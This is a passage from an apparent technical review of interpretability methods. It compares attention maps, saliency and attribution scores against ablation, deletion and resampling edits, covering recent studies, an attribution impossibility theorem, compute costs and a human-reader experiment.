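The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because Serrano and Smith took it with respect to the same weights they then edited. Attention was still better than a random order in many cases, and they describe it as a noisy predictor of importance. They note that their results cover only classifiers and the final attention layer. A changed decision would be too coarse a measure in translation, where almost any edit might change the chosen word.

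### Attention and causal effect in newer models

In a study of compressed text, attention clearly pointed to the wrong layers. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised a single input vector until a model could reproduce a long passage from it, 1,438 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B. When they put such a vector in front of multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from 61.9% to about 41%, although each question was still there in full. The vector received 20–60% of the attention in some layers. A reader of the attention map could easily conclude that the vector was drawing attention away from the question.

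They tested this by blocking attention to the vector. The layers with the most attention to it were late in the network, but blocking any one of them changed almost nothing. That alone would be weak evidence, since other late layers might do the same work. So they also blocked layers cumulatively, starting from either end:

- When they started from the first layer, accuracy returned to normal after the first several layers, with all the late connections still open.
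- When they started from the last layer, accuracy stayed low until the block reached the early layers.

The late connections were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the damage. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the tests on Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B and got the same result, but all three models are small, and an optimised vector of this kind may behave quite differently from a word.

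Attention weights can also show which kind of input matters without showing which individual inputs matter most. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a model trained on a number theory problem with numbered inputs. The attention map correctly suggests that inputs at prime positions matter. But input 11, one of the two most attended, is not among the ten with the largest effects under activation patching. Input 31 has the largest effect but gets less than 1% of the attention in the head shown.

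*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in a model with learned weights for how much each layer draws on earlier outputs. In the MLPs, removing the earlier output with the largest weight lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.25. Removing the original word vectors, which had less than half that weight, lowered it by 6.38.

In a robot-control study, the attention map did not show the effect of an edit that other measures detected. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how the last third of a model's layers update its internal state, carrying over part of the updates from earlier layers. This raised the robots' success rate by an average of 4.0 percentage points across the main experiments. To see what changed inside the model π0.5, they painted over the target object in the camera image and measured how far a late internal state moved.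 The relative change was 0.056 in the original model and 0.087 with the edit. Painting over background areas of the same size had a smaller effect in both versions. With the edit, gradient saliency also shifted towards the object in all five groups of tasks, but the share of attention on the object stayed almost the same.

There was little reason to expect this edit to change the attention map, because it acts on the running vector and leaves the attention mechanism alone. The result is therefore less damaging to attention maps than it may seem. Still, a developer who monitored only attention would have missed a change in how strongly the model responds to an object. Gradient saliency, also a passive method, agreed with the input edit.

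The practical gain is less certain than the internal change. The edited π0.5 succeeded in 50.1% of the 2,500 simulated runs, compared with 48.2% for the original, and most of the improvement came from one of the five groups. On a real robot, the edited model succeeded in 19 of 40 trials and the original in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (Santana and Vico, 2026) compares attention with behaviour. Santana and Vico gave Qwen3.5-4B a tool that always failed. After at least five failed attempts and a rise in the model's uncertainty, they inserted one of five messages, or none, and recorded whether the model gave up. They ran every condition on the same 50 tasks, and measured attention to the message on the 36 tasks that had data for all five messages.

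| Inserted message | Mean attention to it | Runs abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.30 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.43 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.47 | 14% |
| First-person reassurance with its words scrambled | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention but had no effect on how often the model gave up. Santana and Vico think attention increased with how surprising the words were. The message that did have an effect includes "You can stop if you want", so its influence may come more from that direct permission than from its tone.

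The study is a narrow test of attention. It covers one layer of one small model, and 24 of the model's 32 layers use a different kind of attention. It also compares attention across texts, whereas people normally use an attention map to compare words within one text. The result rules out reading a high weight as a sign that a message will change what the model does, but it provides little evidence about how attention ranks words within a message.

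A five-day student project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz compared sentences within one text. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reasoned about invented court cases, and the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its importance under resampling was 0.23. Much of the attention went to recent sentences. But the project used five cases with ten continuations each, and a share estimated from ten continuations can easily be off by 15 percentage points. Noise of that size would weaken the correlation even if attention tracked importance well.

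### Limits of saliency maps and attribution scores

Other passive methods have been disputed for as long as attention has. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't edit the input. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the saliency map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the model learned. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces sharper pictures, failed. Its maps mostly traced edges in the image.

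Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replied that the test is easy to misread. Maps of uninformative noise can pass it because noise changes every time. A reasonable map may stay partly the same, because features that were strongly active before the randomised layers often remain influential after them. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, and failing does not by itself show that it is unfaithful.

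In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for reasonably flexible models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a slight increase in a feature would raise the output. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on a given input and on a baseline input. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. Two widely used methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, meet both conditions.

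With a single feature x and a baseline of 0, the reason is easy to see. Take two models:

f(x) = x

h(x) = 3x − 2x²

At x = 1, f and h both equal 1, and at the baseline both equal 0, so completeness forces a score of 1 in each case. Evaluating them at x = 1.1 reveals a difference that the scores don't show, since f rises to 1.1 while h falls to 0.88. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model several times.

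The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. They would distinguish f from h, since the slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1, but they can fail for larger changes. The proof shows that a complete and linear method can fail, but not how often it does on the models people use.

### Where passive methods do well

Passive methods have the advantage of not altering the run. Reading attention weights or gradients cannot push a model into an unnatural internal state, trigger self-repair or make it process a sentence it would never have written. However useful the readings are, they come from the run that actually took place. Collecting them also takes little enough compute to repeat on millions of texts.

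Passive readings can also predict the effects of edits well once researchers have calibrated them. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to predict how much less likely an answer becomes when part of the prompt is removed. They found that averaging the attention of all heads is unreliable because heads do different things. In one example, the answer gives the lengths of a player's field goals. One head attends to the three distances in the source text, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated passages.

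Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θₕ for each head and scores source i by

τᵢ = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ,ᵢ

where Aₕ,ᵢ is the attention that head h pays to the source while the model writes the answer. To learn the coefficients, they remove random parts of many training prompts and fit the scores to the measured effects. After that, a new text needs no removals at all.

Suppose one head gives the relevant sentence a weight of 0.6 and the first token 0.1, and a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The plain averages are 0.35 and 0.45, so the first token ranks higher. Weighting the heads by coefficients of 1 and 0 instead gives scores of 0.6 and 0.1, so the relevant sentence ranks higher.

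Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that make many removals for each text, with several times less computation. When they used it to drop unimportant passages from the prompt, models answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset better.

This is the strongest case for attention so far, and it depends on edits. The coefficients come from removing text, so they can mislead in the same ways that removing text does. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, where the readings add almost no overhead while the model writes. The method learns from runs that ended in a correct answer, which may be a drawback for debugging, since developers mostly want explanations of wrong answers.

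A passive reading can also suggest which edit to try first. In one case study by Tenney and colleagues, a model sets up a school mathematics problem correctly but calculates wrongly. The saliency map is spread evenly over all the earlier intermediate results, so the developer reasonably suspects that the calculation notes in the worked examples are a distraction, and removes them. The new map concentrates on the right numbers, but the model still gets the sum wrong, which refutes her hypothesis. If she had looked only at the second map, she might have thought the problem was solved.

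### When a ranking and an edit disagree

An edit measures the effect of one particular change, and a slightly different change can give another ranking, so the edit is not necessarily the correct answer in such comparisons. In the three-item example, removing item 1 raises the sum from 0.80 to 1.40 if the other weights are rescaled, but lowers it to 0.70 if they are not. The same item therefore counts against the decision in the first test and in favour of it in the second. Serrano and Smith chose to rescale the weights for a good reason, which was to keep the result from shrinking in a way that never occurred in training.

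*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how much the results of an edit can depend on its implementation. It compares two ways of removing each of 144 attention heads in turn on a copying task. The corrected implementation sets a head's output to zero before the projection, the step in which a layer mixes the outputs of its heads. The naive one zeroes part of the vector after the projection, when each number may combine several heads, so it does not isolate one head. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. An attention map that picked out the five heads on one list would therefore have missed all five on the other.

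The corrected version ranked heads almost the same way on new data (a correlation of 0.974), and removing its top five had a larger effect than removing random heads or others from the same layers. However, those five heads were not reliably specific to copying. The paper recommends running such controls, and using a measure that can still rise or fall, before drawing a causal conclusion from a large effect or from no effect.

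Testing a model with several different edits is more informative than using only one. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) does this with a model of gene activity, using 2,000 cells and 280 genetic changes per condition. Making attention uniform in the five or ten highest-ranked heads left the model's prediction score at 0.703–0.704. Switching heads off had no effect either, nor did removing MLPs from up to three layers. All three kinds of edit are unlikely to have failed for the same technical reason. But the score might respond to very little, so such a test also needs an edit that does lower it.

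A passive explanation and an edit can disagree and both be correct. If two sentences contain the same fact, an attention map can show that the model drew on the first, while removing that sentence can show that it wasn't necessary.

### Cost and access

Passive explanations and edits differ greatly in how much compute they need. Suppose a model has written 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, and a researcher wants to know which sentences matter.

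| Method | Work required | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 1 pass over the text | 0 |
| Gradient saliency for one chosen sentence | 1 pass forwards and 1 backwards | 0 |
| Attention knockout, one sentence at a time | 51 passes, including one without the edit | 0 |
| Deleting each sentence and regenerating each later one | 1,176 regenerated sentences | 23,520 |
| Resampling, 100 continuations from each sentence | 5,000 continuations | 2,550,000 |

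The fourth row leaves out pairs of neighbouring sentences. In the last row, a continuation from the first sentence replaces all 50 sentences and one from the last replaces only a single sentence, so the average continuation is 25.5 sentences, or 510 tokens. The total is 2,550 times the length of the original text. The gap in running time is also large, because a single pass can process all the tokens of an existing text together.

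A sensible compromise is to rank all the sentences with a method that takes little compute, then resample only at the top few. Resampling at five sentences reduces the count to 500 continuations. If the ranking's correlation with resampling is only about 0.2, it is quite likely to leave out the sentence that matters most. Resampling at a few randomly chosen sentences as well would show how much the ranking misses.

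The methods that take less compute need more access to the model. Those in the first three rows require its internals, so they are possible only with open models or inside the company that built the model. Deleting and resampling work on text alone, but they need a service that accepts a prefill and returns the raw reasoning. If a provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, an outside researcher can't continue from the original prefix because they don't have it. If the provider refuses prefills, the researcher can edit the prompt but not the model's own turn. An open model avoids both problems, and most of the experiments on written reasoning have used one.

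### Tests with human readers

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solved 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again, always choosing the most likely token to avoid randomness. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the new sentence had a clearly different meaning.

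They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions. Each question marked a later sentence and four earlier ones, and showed what the later sentence would change into. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would cause that change. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

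The result is good evidence that readers cannot predict this kind of edit, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solves the problem. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". When that sentence is deleted, the model instead writes a sentence that begins "So first, maybe I should find". The deletion changed the next sentence, but the model may still have used the 60 metres a sentence later and reached the same total. Participants who chose the sentence that states the distance answered incorrectly, but their choice may be a reasonable account of where the number came from.

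Levy and colleagues tested reading without any tool, so their participants had no saliency map and could not make their own edits. Tenney and colleagues cite earlier work in which people could make sense of saliency maps while doing a task, but that is easier than correctly predicting what the model will do. There is even less evidence for editing tools, since neither the Seq2Seq-Vis paper nor the TokenScope paper reports testing whether users reach correct conclusions.

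Researchers could use the same 50 questions for such a test. One group would see only the text, another would also see a saliency map, and a third could make a limited number of edits, but not the edit the question asks about. The third group would need enough time to try several edits, and the researchers would have to include that time when comparing the groups.
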